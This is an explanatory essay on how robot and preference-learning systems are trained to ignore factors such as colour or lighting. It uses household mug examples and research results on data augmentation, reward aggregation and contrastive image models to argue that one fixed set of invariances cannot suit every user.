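# Invariances That Are Nuisance for One Person and Signal for Another

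## What a learning system is trained to ignore, and who decides

Household robots, chatbots and other systems that act for people have to learn what those people want from limited evidence, such as a few recorded examples, some choices or an instruction. Part of this is learning what to ignore. A robot that fetches cups should work whether the kitchen light is on or off, so engineers train it to ignore the lighting. They usually settle on one list of things to ignore for all future users.

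Suppose Ruth and Omar share a kitchen and a robot, and each asks it for "my mug". Ruth will drink from any mug in the cupboard, but Omar means the blue one. The mug's colour, the light in the room and the route the robot takes to the table are all *factors*, aspects of a situation or a behaviour that can each vary on their own. A model has an *invariance* to a factor when its output stays the same as that factor changes. A factor is *nuisance* for a person if changing it never changes what they want, and *signal* if changing it sometimes does. Colour is nuisance for Ruth. It is signal for Omar, who may not care whether the other mugs are red or white, but would have the wrong mug if his blue one were swapped for a red one. A robot with an invariance to colour works well for Ruth but brings Omar his mug only by luck, even though both used the same words.

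### Rewards, policies and comparisons

Engineers can teach a robot what someone wants in two main ways. One is to train a *policy*, the rule by which the robot picks an action in each situation, directly from *demonstrations*. These are recordings of a person doing the task as they want it done, often by steering the robot's arm remotely. Training adjusts the policy until its actions match the recorded ones. The other way is to first build a *reward function*, which scores behaviour by how well it matches what a person wants, and then search for a policy that scores highly.

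A reward function needs evidence too, and much of it comes from pairwise comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. This works for tasks that people can recognise but cannot perform themselves, such as making an oddly shaped robot do a backflip. To turn choices into scores they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the chance that a person prefers A is

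P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp is the exponential function and a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each of its steps. With a score of 2 for the blue mug and 1 for the red, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73% for blue. Only the gap between the scores counts, so 10 against 9 also gives 73%, and equal scores give 50%. Training moves the scores until the predicted percentages fit the recorded choices. Omar, who picks blue every time, drives the two scores apart. Ruth picks at random, or ticks the "equally good" option that Christiano and colleagues offered, and her answers hold the scores together.

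The same formula underlies most reward models for chatbots, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it their canonical basis. One weakness is that a choice between two clips does not show which factor decided it. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an annotator who must give a single verdict when one run is faster and another is safer. They let annotators name the qualities they cared about and compare the runs on each one separately. Across six tasks, the resulting policies beat those built from single verdicts or success labels by 38 percentage points.

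### What a representation leaves out

Reward functions and policies usually work on a *representation* of a camera image rather than the raw image. A representation is a compressed description of the situation, in practice a list of numbers that another part of the model computes from the image. Compression is useful because most of what a camera records is irrelevant to the task, but the reward function or policy cannot use any information that the representation leaves out.

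If a representation keeps a mug's shape and position but drops its colour, a blue mug and a red mug of the same shape in the same spot produce the same list of numbers. Every reward function computed from those numbers gives the two mugs the same score, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts 50% for any choice between them. Omar could answer ten thousand comparisons without changing that prediction. The only fix is to rebuild the representation from data that still contain colour.

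Invariance is easier to undo when the representation still encodes colour and only the policy has learned to ignore it. New examples from Omar can then train the policy to use colour again.

### How a designer makes colour stop mattering

The usual tool is *data augmentation*, which means adding altered copies of training examples with the label or action unchanged. Here is how it works for the mug.

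1. Take one demonstration: video of a red mug on a counter, together with the arm movements that picked it up.
2. Copy it, and repaint the mug blue in every frame of the copy.
3. Keep the recorded arm movements exactly as they were.
4. Train the policy on the original and the copy together.

Before step 2, redness predicted where to reach as well as any other cue, because the mug was always red. After step 2, a policy that relies on redness makes errors on the blue copies, which training penalises. Shape and position predict the right movement in both versions, so the policy learns to rely on them instead. With enough colours in the training data, the policy moves the same way for all of them. The same method works on a reward function, by copying a comparison, repainting the mug in one clip, and keeping the person's answer.

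Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ReShoot*, did this with whole videos. Their software traces the outlines in each recorded frame, and a video generator redraws the scene inside those outlines with a new appearance. In one experiment, they started with 100 demonstrations of four placing tasks, such as putting a slipper on a shelf, in which every object was black. They redrew each demonstration seven times in other colours. In tests with black objects, a policy trained only on the originals succeeded in 21 of 40 trials, and a policy also trained on the copies succeeded in 23. With recoloured objects, the first policy failed all 40 trials, while the second succeeded in 19.

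A second experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that the instruction matters as much as the picture. The robot had learned to pick up a red cube. The copies showed a blue cube, and the software rewrote the instruction to name the blue one. When both cubes lay on the table and the instruction asked for blue, the policy with augmentation delivered the blue cube in 9 of 21 trials, and the policy without it delivered it in none. The repainting was the same kind as before, but here it taught the robot to pay attention to colour because the colour word in the instruction changed along with the paint. The instruction "my mug" contains no colour word, so a repainted copy paired with it can teach only that any colour will do.

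*Domain randomization* applies the idea inside a simulator. An engineer computes one successful movement, then has the simulator draw the scene many times with random colours, textures and lighting while the movement stays fixed. Tobin, Fong and colleagues wrote an early paper on it in 2017, aiming to transfer neural networks from simulation to the real world. Simulators can also vary things that an image editor cannot, such as friction or the mug's position. If the mug moves, the old movement would miss it, so a planner computes a new one. The policy's actions then differ between copies and only the goal stays constant, but the designer has still treated the mug's starting position as something that should not change what the user gets.

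Engineers have good reasons to do all this. Robot demonstrations take a lot of work to record. Kim and colleagues note that DROID, a widely used public collection, took about 50 people 12 months. Policies that learn from a narrow set of scenes also break easily, which the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) attributes to their relying on visual cues that happen to accompany the demonstrations. In *ExoGS* (2026), policies trained only on real recordings often failed completely once object colour, background or lighting changed. Varying viewpoint, appearance, background and object position expanded the dataset to twenty times its original size and gave much better results. The added variation helped little with unscrewing a bottle cap, where the problem was slipping and jamming.

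The gain does not require more data. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) kept the amount of training data constant but replaced half of it with versions that had new surroundings or a new work surface. When unfamiliar objects were present, success rose from 18.0% to 45.3%, with 150 trials per training recipe. The study trained only one policy per task and recipe, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

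### A large case: MolmoBot

Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, took domain randomization about as far as anyone has with MolmoBot, a family of robot policies that learn entirely in simulation. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes 1.7 million simulated runs in more than 94,000 indoor environments. The designers chose to vary:

- the number, position, type, brightness and colour of the lights, and their shadows
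- surface materials and textures
- friction, inertia and the damping of joints (how strongly a hinge or slide resists motion as it speeds up)
- the starting positions of objects and of the robot's arm
- the placement and lens settings of the cameras
- the wording of the instruction

During training they altered the images again, shifting colours at random, blurring, and turning some pictures grey.

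MolmoBot was trained without real robot data, but it succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real-world pick-and-place trials. π0.5, a leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2%. This comparison reflects the whole training recipe, not any single part of it. When the team held the number of runs at 50,000 and increased only the number of environments, performance barely changed, so adding more environments probably didn't make the difference.

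MolmoBot's training uses random colour shifts and grey pictures to push the policy to ignore colour. But it also includes a task in which two containers differ only in colour and the instruction specifies which to use, such as the red plate. This task made up 15% of the training mix for one of the two robots. In simulation, MolmoBot finished 60.0% of the colour tasks and 57.7% of ordinary tasks of putting an object into a container, although the two tests used different rendering software. So heavy augmentation need not erase a factor if another part of the training makes it matter. In effect, the designers treated colour as signal when the instruction names it and as nuisance otherwise. That rule helps with "the blue mug" but not with "my mug", which doesn't name a colour. The team also froze the image encoder, the part that computes the representation, so later training cannot recover anything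 the encoder omits.

### The list is a claim about users

Other teams have drawn up different lists. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) covers camera position, lighting colour and tabletop texture. *AffordSim* (2026) adds the object's texture and position. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) uses about 3,000 backgrounds and 1,000 table textures, and its designers set by hand what they considered reasonable ranges for lighting, camera position and the robot's controller.

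The two projects treat the colour of the object to be handled in opposite ways. Tandon and colleagues preserve it by masking the robot and the task objects and repainting only their surroundings. Kim and colleagues change it, and in their simulation experiments object colour was the most common edit, at 37%. Both teams leave some of these choices to a model. In *Augmentron*, a language model reads the task description and names the objects to protect. In *ReShoot*, a model chooses each edit from six types that the designers listed. Neither pipeline includes a step for consulting the eventual user.

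This is harmless in the experiments themselves. If success means that the cup ends up on the saucer, colour is irrelevant by definition. But when a robot fetches a mug for someone at home, the task alone doesn't determine whether it matters that the mug is blue. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* with the request "get my mug", and conclude that designers cannot know in advance which factors are irrelevant when users differ. Their test tasks include "go to any goal", where colour is a nuisance, and "go to the yellow goal", where it is signal.

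A user's *indifference set* contains every factor that is nuisance for that user. Colour is in Ruth's set but not in Omar's. A list of factors to ignore is safe for a user only if every factor on it is in that user's indifference set. A single list for everybody must therefore stay within the overlap of all users' sets, the *common set*, which can shrink but never grow as users join. A designer who varies the kitchen lighting assumes that nobody's idea of the right mug depends on the lighting, which is very likely true. Repainting the mug while keeping the action the same assumes that every user will accept any colour, which is false because Omar does not.

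## Why no single set of ignored factors fits every user

Suppose a lodger, Ines, moves in with Ruth and Omar. She will drink from a mug of any colour, but she wants the robot to stay off the rug where her dog sleeps. Of the factors colour, light and route, Ruth's indifference set contains all three, Omar's contains light and route, and Ines's contains colour and light. Ines's arrival shrinks the common set, where everyone's indifference sets overlap, from light and route to light alone.

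### How fast the common set shrinks

Suppose each person is indifferent to a given factor with probability 0.95, independently of everyone else. The probability that all n people are indifferent to it is 0.95 to the power n, which is 0.36 for 20 people and 0.08 for 50. Out of ten such factors, a designer could expect to ignore 9.5 safely for one person, 3.6 for 20 people and fewer than one for 50, even though each person cares about only 0.5 of the ten on average.

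Tastes are unlikely to be independent, though, and correlation changes the numbers a lot. Suppose nine factors in ten are like lighting, which nobody cares about, and the tenth is like colour, which each person cares about with probability one half. A person is still indifferent to a randomly chosen factor with probability 0.95 (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), but the chance that 20 people are all indifferent to it is now 0.90, and it stays at 0.90 for 50,000 people. Correlation can also empty the common set. If each factor matters to exactly one person in a group of 20, the average person is still indifferent to 95% of factors, but there is no factor that everyone ignores. The average level of indifference is therefore a poor guide to the size of the common set, which depends mostly on whether people care about the same factors.

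### What more feedback cannot repair

If the representation leaves out colour, more feedback from Omar can't bring it back. A short calculation shows how large the resulting error is.

Let r be Omar's reward, s everything about the scene except colour, and h(s) the robot's colour-blind estimate of the reward. For a fixed s, the average squared error over the possible colours splits into two parts:

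E[(r − h(s))² | s] = Var(r | s) + (E[r | s] − h(s))²

Training can change only h(s), which appears only in the last term. That term falls to zero when h(s) equals Omar's average reward over colours, so this average is the best colour-blind estimate. The remaining error, averaged over scenes, is E[Var(r | s)], the expected conditional variance. It measures how much the reward varies when everything except colour is fixed, and more data cannot reduce it.

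Suppose Omar's reward is +1 for a blue mug and −1 for a red one, and the two are equally common. If a model ignores colour, its best estimate is 0 for every mug, with a mean squared error of 1. If 80% of the mugs are blue, the best estimate rises to 0.6 and the error is still 0.64. Ruth's reward doesn't vary with colour, so ignoring colour adds no error to the estimate of her reward.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, proved this bound for invariances in general. They also proved a version for classification, where an invariant model does best by assigning the most common label in each group of cases it cannot tell apart. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) builds on these bounds to derive similar ones for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

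A robot that ignores a factor its user cares about will sometimes fetch the wrong object. Suppose Omar's blue mug sits next to a red one of the same shape, and a coin flip decides which goes on the left. A colour-blind robot will fetch the blue mug half the time, whether it always takes the left mug, always takes the nearer one, or chooses at random. A robot that sees colour can succeed every time. A regular habit can hide this problem. If Omar hangs his mug on the left hook nine days in ten, a colour-blind robot that always takes the left mug will succeed 90% of the time, but it can no longer rely on that rule once somebody rearranges the hooks.

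Wang and colleagues measured the same limit on a robot arm. They built mirror symmetry into its policy, so that flipping the scene left to right also flipped the action. This did no harm when the task was to stack a triangle on a cube. It did harm when the task was to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, because a mirror-symmetric policy cannot distinguish left from right. If c is the share of stacking tasks in the mix, the highest success rate possible in theory is 0.5 + 0.5c. The measured success rates closely matched this limit, while a network without the symmetry performed about equally well on every mix.

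Wang and colleagues also tested a network that ignored rotations and mirror flips on printed digits. It recognised 63% of sixes and 76% of nines, against 95% and 96% for an ordinary network. The theoretical cap for the invariant network on sixes and nines was 50%, and they suspect it exceeded this because in some fonts a six is not exactly an upside-down nine. On eights, which look the same upside down, it did slightly better than the ordinary network (95.9% against 93.7%).

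Feedback about a missing factor can also make a robot behave worse. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carried a cup and learned from people pushing it. In one example, the robot's list of things a person might care about included the cup's distance from the table but not its tilt. When someone pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, a standard learning method treated the push as evidence about distance from the table, so it changed the wrong weight and the arm began to oscillate. Omar would have the same problem if he pulled the gripper away from a red mug on the left and over to his blue one on the right, because a colour-blind robot could learn only that he likes mugs on the right.

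Their remedy is to check how well each push fits the factors on the list. If a push moves the cup closer to the table but a much gentler push would have done the same, the person probably wanted something else, and the robot should learn little from it. This greatly reduced the wrong learning, but the robot still could not learn to keep the cup upright, because tilt was not on the list. The check can also fail when a listed factor happens to fit the push. Omar's pull to the right looks like a preference for the right-hand side, and only later pulls, with the mugs in other places, would contradict that.

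### Opposite tastes cancel out

So far a designer has removed colour on purpose. Combining several people's feedback into one reward can remove it without anyone deciding to.

Suppose everyone gives a red mug a score of 0. Half the users give a blue mug +1 and the other half give it −1. The average score for blue is 0, the same as for red, so the pooled reward doesn't depend on colour. A robot that follows the pooled reward therefore behaves as if no user cares about colour, although all of them do.

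Reward models trained on comparisons have this problem too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a model isn't given something that affects people's answers, such as who is answering. A model trained on numerical scores to minimise squared error learns the average score. A model trained on pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of choices it wins, averaged over all the options it could face. If half the users prefer blue and half prefer red, each colour wins half the time, so the two get equal scores.

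When users split unevenly, colour does affect the score, but in the majority's favour. If 60% choose blue, the Bradley-Terry model scores blue about 0.4 higher than red. However small the gap, a robot that always picks the highest score will bring blue to everyone, including the 40% who wanted red. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the same 60/40 split for chatbots, between people who like direct answers and people who like careful caveats. She argues that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist.

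With three options, the winner can be something few people would have chosen for themselves. If 40% of users rank the mugs blue, white, red, another 40% rank them red, white, blue, and the remaining 20% put white first and choose at random between the other two, white beats each of the other colours 60% of the time. Its Borda count is therefore 0.60, while blue and red each score 0.45. Everybody gets a white mug, although 80% would prefer another colour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of Borda count to favour compromise answers and mark down polarising ones. That can be sensible when a group has to share one result, such as a single set of mugs for an office, but it is unnecessary when a robot fetches one mug for one person.

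Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth +10. Mentioning the grant is then worth +1.2 per user on average, but 80% of the choices favour leaving it out, so the learned reward ranks leaving it out higher. They proved that no method that sees only people's choices can always recover the ranking by average reward, even from unlimited choices.

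*AllotNet* (2026) models how people judge the allocation of humanitarian aid. A single reward fitted to judgements from many cultures could produce a rule that none of those cultures holds, so *AllotNet* fits several sets of weights and uses recorded background information to choose among them.

Recording who gave each answer also helps. A crowd of people like Ruth, choosing at random between blue and red, would produce the same 50/50 record as two equal camps with opposite tastes. Repeated answers from each person distinguish the two cases, since Ruth's choices vary and Omar's don't. Researchers have measured gains from modelling chatbot raters individually.

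Even anonymous records can show signs that something is hidden. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used chatbot comparisons in which half the labels were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the models which was which. The text of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores when a model was trained on both halves, compared with 89% when it was trained on the helpfulness half alone and 77% on the harmlessness half alone.

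Pooling preserves preferences that everyone shares, if they are strong enough. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) gives a condition for this. Suppose a run lasts L steps, each person's own reward at each step is between −M and M, and everyone attaches a penalty K to an unsafe step. The total personal rewards of two runs can then differ by at most 2LM. If K is larger than that, the pooled reward ranks every safe run above every unsafe one, whatever else people disagree about. With ten steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, a penalty above 20 is enough.

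### The price of ignoring nothing

Ignoring factors is risky, but a robot that keeps all of them and learns each user's preferences from scratch has far more to learn. Ten factors with two possible values each, such as blue or red and light on or off, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different cases. If a person's reward could depend on the combination in any way, the robot couldn't infer the reward in one case from the reward in another, so it would need evidence on all 1,024. If only three factors matter and the robot knows which three, it can ignore the other seven and learn about just 8 cases, a 128-fold reduction.

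A similar result holds for smooth functions. In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) studied kernel ridge regression, a standard curve-fitting method. They proved that if a finite group of transformations leaves the right answer unchanged, building in that invariance multiplies the effective number of examples by the size of the group. Flipping seven two-valued factors in every combination gives 128 transformations, the same as 1,024 / 8. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) also found a gain that approaches the size of the group as the data grow. Designers like invariances because they reduce the number of examples needed, and someone like Ruth does benefit from this.

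The 1,024 is a worst case, however, because people's preferences usually have more structure. If each factor raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, the robot needs to learn ten weights instead of 1,024 separate scores.

Learning a person's weights gets easier still if most of them are zero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, give the example of someone who chooses a phone by its price, camera and interface and pays little attention to where it was made. For additive rewards with d factors and n comparisons, the best achievable error is proportional to d/n, or to k log(d/k)/n if only k factors matter. Leaving out constants, if three factors matter, the error falls from 10/n to 3.6/n when there are ten factors in total, and from 1,000/n to about 17/n when there are a thousand.

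The learner doesn't have to know in advance which three factors matter. A common technique adds a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues proved that this method comes close to the best possible rate under some conditions on the data. This considerably weakens the case for a designer's list, because a robot could keep colour in its representation and let Ruth's answers reduce its weight to zero. But the method needs each factor as a separate input and comparisons from Ruth herself. It also assumes that effects add up, which is false if, for example, someone cares about a mug's colour only when guests are coming.

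### Why designers can't simply keep to the common set

Designers could ignore only the factors that no user cares about, such as the lighting, and let the robot learn the rest. This is right for factors that really matter to no one, because every user benefits and nobody loses anything.

To choose one set of factors for a robot to ignore, a designer would need to know what doesn't matter to each user, including people who haven't bought the robot yet. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on how robots represent their tasks and concluded that it is unrealistic to specify in advance every feature that may matter to a person.

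Even if a designer knew the common set exactly, it might contain very little. Bobu and colleagues want a representation to capture everything the person cares about and nothing irrelevant. Their formula scores a representation by its closeness to the person's own, minus a penalty for every extra dimension. These aims are compatible for one user but conflict for a population. If each user cares about only three of the ten factors, four users can be enough to cover all ten. No factor is then ignored by all four, so the common set is empty. A representation that serves them all must keep every factor, although seven of the ten are irrelevant to each user. In the worst case, each user has to teach 1,024 cases instead of 8, though the increase is much smaller if their rewards are simple and additive.

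Keeping to the common set is sensible for factors designers are confident about, but they still have to decide what to do with the others. Gârbacea suggests a similar division for chatbots, with safety limits that apply to everyone and personal preferences within those limits.

### Fix it, learn it or ask

A designer has three options for a factor that only some people care about: ignore it for everyone, learn everyone's preference about it, or ask each person whether it matters and learn the preferences only of those who say yes. A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows when each option makes sense.

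Let p be the share of users who care about the factor. Ignoring it costs a user who cares 10 units, in wrong mugs and annoyance. Learning one person's preference costs 3, and asking one question costs 0.5. Suppose that 20% of those who care fail to say so when asked, and lose 10 as before, while the other 80% go on to the learning stage and pay 3. The average costs per user are:

- ignore for everyone: 10p
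- learn for everyone: 3
- ask first: 0.5 + p × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3) = 0.5 + 4.4p

| Share of users who care | Ignore for everyone | Learn for everyone | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 3.00 | 4.46 |

With these numbers, ignoring the factor gives the lowest loss when fewer than about 9% of users care about it, learning it for everyone does when more than about 57% care, and asking does in between. When 90% care, asking does badly mainly because it misses some of them. Even if it missed nobody, its loss would be 3.20, because nearly everyone would answer the question and then go through the learning stage anyway.

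The 20% figure has some support from the 2023 experiments by Peng and colleagues, in which people recognised 79% of the time that a changed factor mattered. The experimenters told participants what to want, so the rate for people's own tastes could be higher or lower.

There is also some evidence that asking people which features matter can take little extra effort. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had 36 people compare pairs of mushrooms that varied in six features, again with assigned preferences. One group only chose the better mushroom. A second group also compared the two on every feature, and took longer and found the task harder than the first. A third group did the same as the second and also described in words which features mattered. They did not take significantly longer than the second group and were no more frustrated. With 12 people in each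 group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

The descriptions were useful for training. The software treated any feature a person left out as irrelevant to that choice, so it swapped that feature's values between the two mushrooms and kept the person's answer. This is data augmentation in which the user's description determines which features to ignore. It helped most when only one of the six features mattered.

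The calculation leaves out indifferent users who say that a factor matters to them, and who would go through the learning stage unnecessarily. If 10% of indifferent users did this, the figure for asking would rise from 0.59 to 0.88 in the first row and from 1.38 to 1.62 in the second. Asking would still have the lowest figure at 20%.

The loss of 10 matters more. It may be reasonable for a mug, but suppose the factor is whether a snack contains nuts, 2% of users are allergic, and a mistake carries a loss of 1,000. Ignoring the factor now gives an average loss of 20 per user. Asking reduces this to 4.55, with one allergic person in five still missed. Learning the factor for everyone gives the lowest loss, 3, even though 98% of users don't need it.

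## Image models that ignore colour and the tasks that need it

Computer vision researchers have measured how much a fixed set of invariances can hurt performance, though across tasks rather than across people. Many teams reuse one image model for different tasks, and one task may need information that another should ignore. For example, colour is irrelevant to recognising a car, but sorting red cars from yellow ones depends entirely on it.

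### How contrastive learning removes colour

Many of these models learn by *contrastive learning*, which needs no labels. For each photograph, the software makes two altered copies, for example by cropping them differently and shifting their colours. The network turns each copy into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Training pulls the embeddings of the two copies together and pushes those of different photographs apart. For one copy, the error to be reduced is

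loss = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ)) ]

where q is the copy's embedding, k⁺ is the embedding of the other copy, and each k⁻ comes from a different photograph. The product q·k measures similarity and is at most 1. The temperature τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count.

Suppose τ is 0.2 and there are two other photographs, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 to the first copy. If the two copies have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.14. If one copy has shifted colours and the network still records colour, the similarity might fall to 0.6, which raises the loss to 0.52. The network can lower the loss again by recording less about colour.

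Designers shift the colours because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and a network could otherwise match them by colour alone and learn little about what they show. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, accept that strong alterations block such shortcuts but object that each alteration also discards information a later task may need.

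### What later tasks lose

Researchers usually reuse a contrastive network by freezing it and training a simple output layer on its embeddings. That layer can use only the information the embeddings retain.

Xiao and colleagues tested this with rotation, which the standard recipe leaves out. They trained a network with MoCo, a widely used contrastive method, and then had it identify which of four ways up a picture was. It was right 61.1% of the time. Adding random rotations to the training reduced this to 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy at recognising 100 kinds of object also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%. They then rotated both copies of each photograph by the same angle, so that the network could match them without ignoring rotation. Accuracy on the four-way task rose only to 45.5%, so the pressure to match differently rotated copies can't explain the whole loss.

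*Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) compares three networks that differed only in how their training images were altered. The first was trained with crops and mirror flips, the second with colour shifts, greyscale and blur, and the third with all five, which is the standard recipe. On computer-generated scenes, an output layer could predict an object's colour with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions explain) of 0.93 from the first network and 0.56 from the second. The second network did better on the object's rotation about one axis, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.66 for the first.

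Real photographs gave these results:

| Later task | Crops and flips | Colour, greyscale and blur | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming flowers (accuracy) | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Recognising everyday objects (accuracy) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Locating points on a face (R²) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

None of these three recipes is best for every task. Adding crops and flips to the other alterations greatly improved results on both recognition tasks but lowered the face score from 0.68 to 0.47, presumably because crops and flips teach a network to disregard position.

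The flower result is harder to interpret. The colour-and-blur network scored 0.20, no better than the 0.21 of an untrained network. Ignoring colour can't be the main reason for the low score, because the standard recipe also shifts colours and did better on flowers than crops and flips alone. However, Zhang and Ma (2022), in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, report that colour shifts help with most categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but harm the learning of flowers.

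### Keeping a separate space for each factor

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to let one network learn several embedding spaces at once. Each space is sensitive to one alteration and invariant to the others, and one further space is invariant to all of them. With rotation and colour, training works like this:

1. Make a first copy of a photograph with a random rotation and a random colour shift.
2. Make copy A with a new rotation and a new colour shift, copy B with the same rotation as the first copy but a new colour shift, and copy C with the same colour shift but a new rotation.
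3. In the fully invariant space, pull the first copy towards A.
4. In the rotation space, pull it towards B and push it away from A and C.
5. In the colour space, pull it towards C and push it away from A and B.

All the spaces draw on one shared network, the *backbone*, so it has to keep information about both colour and rotation. A later task can use the backbone's output or the separate spaces joined together.

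The models trained on about 125,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. With rotation included, the new method scored 65.2% on the which-way-up task, better than MoCo trained without rotations. On iNaturalist, which has photographs of 1,010 species, accuracy rose from MoCo's 36.2% to 44.0% with the backbone and 46.1% with the joined spaces. With the backbone, accuracy also rose from 36.7% to 39.6% on 200 bird species, and from 77.3% to 80.8% on flowers with ten labelled examples of each kind.

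Those comparisons overstate the method's advantage, because this MoCo had trained without rotations. When both methods used the same alterations, including random textures, the method scored 41.7% on iNaturalist and MoCo scored 39.5%. With several output branches on each, the scores were 45.9% and 43.4%. So the separate spaces added two to three points, and the rest of the ten-point gain came from extra alterations and a larger embedding.

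In these tests, adding the colour-sensitive space to the fully invariant one raised accuracy from 38.5% to 42.9% on iNaturalist and from 77.6% to 79.5% on flowers. But adding the texture-sensitive space lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 44.1% when Xiao and colleagues trained an output layer on clean photographs and tested it on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged ones. Texture is a strong cue in clean ImageNet photographs, so the output layer came to depend on it.

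Ericsson and Gouk joined the outputs of their three networks. The average score over six tasks rose from 0.67 for the standard network to 0.71. Three networks that all used the standard recipe reached 0.69 together, so about half of the gain came from having more networks. The mixture's advantage over the three standard networks was largest for locating points on a face, where it scored 0.65 and they scored 0.52.

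Zhang and Ma criticised the separate-spaces method because its backbone still has the same invariances throughout. They trained different depths of the network on different sets of alterations, which confines the less useful invariances to the deepest layers. The designer still chooses those invariances, and the choice applies to every later task.

### One network with adjustable invariances

A network can also take its invariances as an input. *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision* (Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues, 2023) gives the network a vector i with one entry per alteration, where 1 means "ignore this" and 0 means "stay sensitive to it". For each batch of photographs, the software sets the entries at random, applies only the alterations marked 1, and feeds the same vector to the network. In one version, small auxiliary networks generate the main network's weights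 from the vector. The compute-intensive training happens once and the same network then serves every later task, which is what "amortised" refers to.

For a new task with n labelled examples, the main network stays frozen. Only the vector i and an output layer φ change, to minimise

(1/n) Σ loss(φ · h(xⱼ; i), yⱼ)

where h(xⱼ; i) is the embedding of picture j under the setting i, and yⱼ is its label. Nobody has to say which factors matter, because training moves each entry in whichever direction reduces the error. Entries can also settle between 0 and 1.

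Let c be +1 for a blue mug and −1 for a red one. The network passes on (1 − i)c, and the output layer multiplies this by a weight w. Omar rates blue +1 and red −1. Starting from i = 0.5 and w = 1, the predictions are +0.5 and −0.5, and the squared error is 0.25. The error's slope is 1 with respect to i and −0.5 with respect to w, so a gradient-descent step of size 0.2 gives i = 0.3 and w = 1.1. The predictions become +0.77 and −0.77, and the error falls to 0.05. Ruth rates both mugs 0. From the same start, her slopes are −1 and 0.5, so i rises to 0.7 and w falls to 0.9. The step makes the network more sensitive to colour for Omar and less sensitive for Ruth.

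With one factor, w alone could have been enough. In a real network, changing one entry of the vector changes the whole embedding, which the output layer can't do.

An earlier experiment shows the fitting on real pictures. Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *HyperInvariances*, trained an adjustable network on coloured, rotated handwritten digits and then gave it coloured, rotated Japanese characters. One new task was to name the character, which should ignore both rotation and colour. The other was to name the angle, out of seven, which should ignore only colour. The fitted strengths, in per cent, were:

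| Labels per class | Naming the character: rotation, colour | Accuracy | Naming the angle: rotation, colour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61, 65 | 33.3% | 35, 75 | 55.8% |
| 20 | 60, 74 | 42.1% | 6, 88 | 74.4% |
| 50 | 63, 80 | 49.2% | 2, 93 | 81.1% |
| 200 | 72, 91 | 54.2% | 0, 90 | 86.9% |

With ten labels per angle, or 70 in all, the vector still suppressed about a third of the rotation information the task needed, but with 140 labels it suppressed almost none. An ordinary shared network did worse at every size, scoring 45.7% on angles with ten labels per angle and 83.0% with 200.

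The 2023 version worked on photographs. Over ten tasks, the average score was 72.7 for the adjustable network and 67.8 for the standard MoCo network. Retraining the whole standard network for each task, within the same time limit, gave 71.5. The largest gains were on tasks where position matters, such as locating facial points on photographs of celebrities, where the score rose from 61.0 to 82.0. The score on flowers fell from 82.4 to 81.3. With a different type of network and more training photographs, full retraining scored slightly higher than the adjustable network, 74.1 against 73.7. The adjustable network's advantage there is that it has very little to learn and store for each task.

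### What alterations do besides removing information

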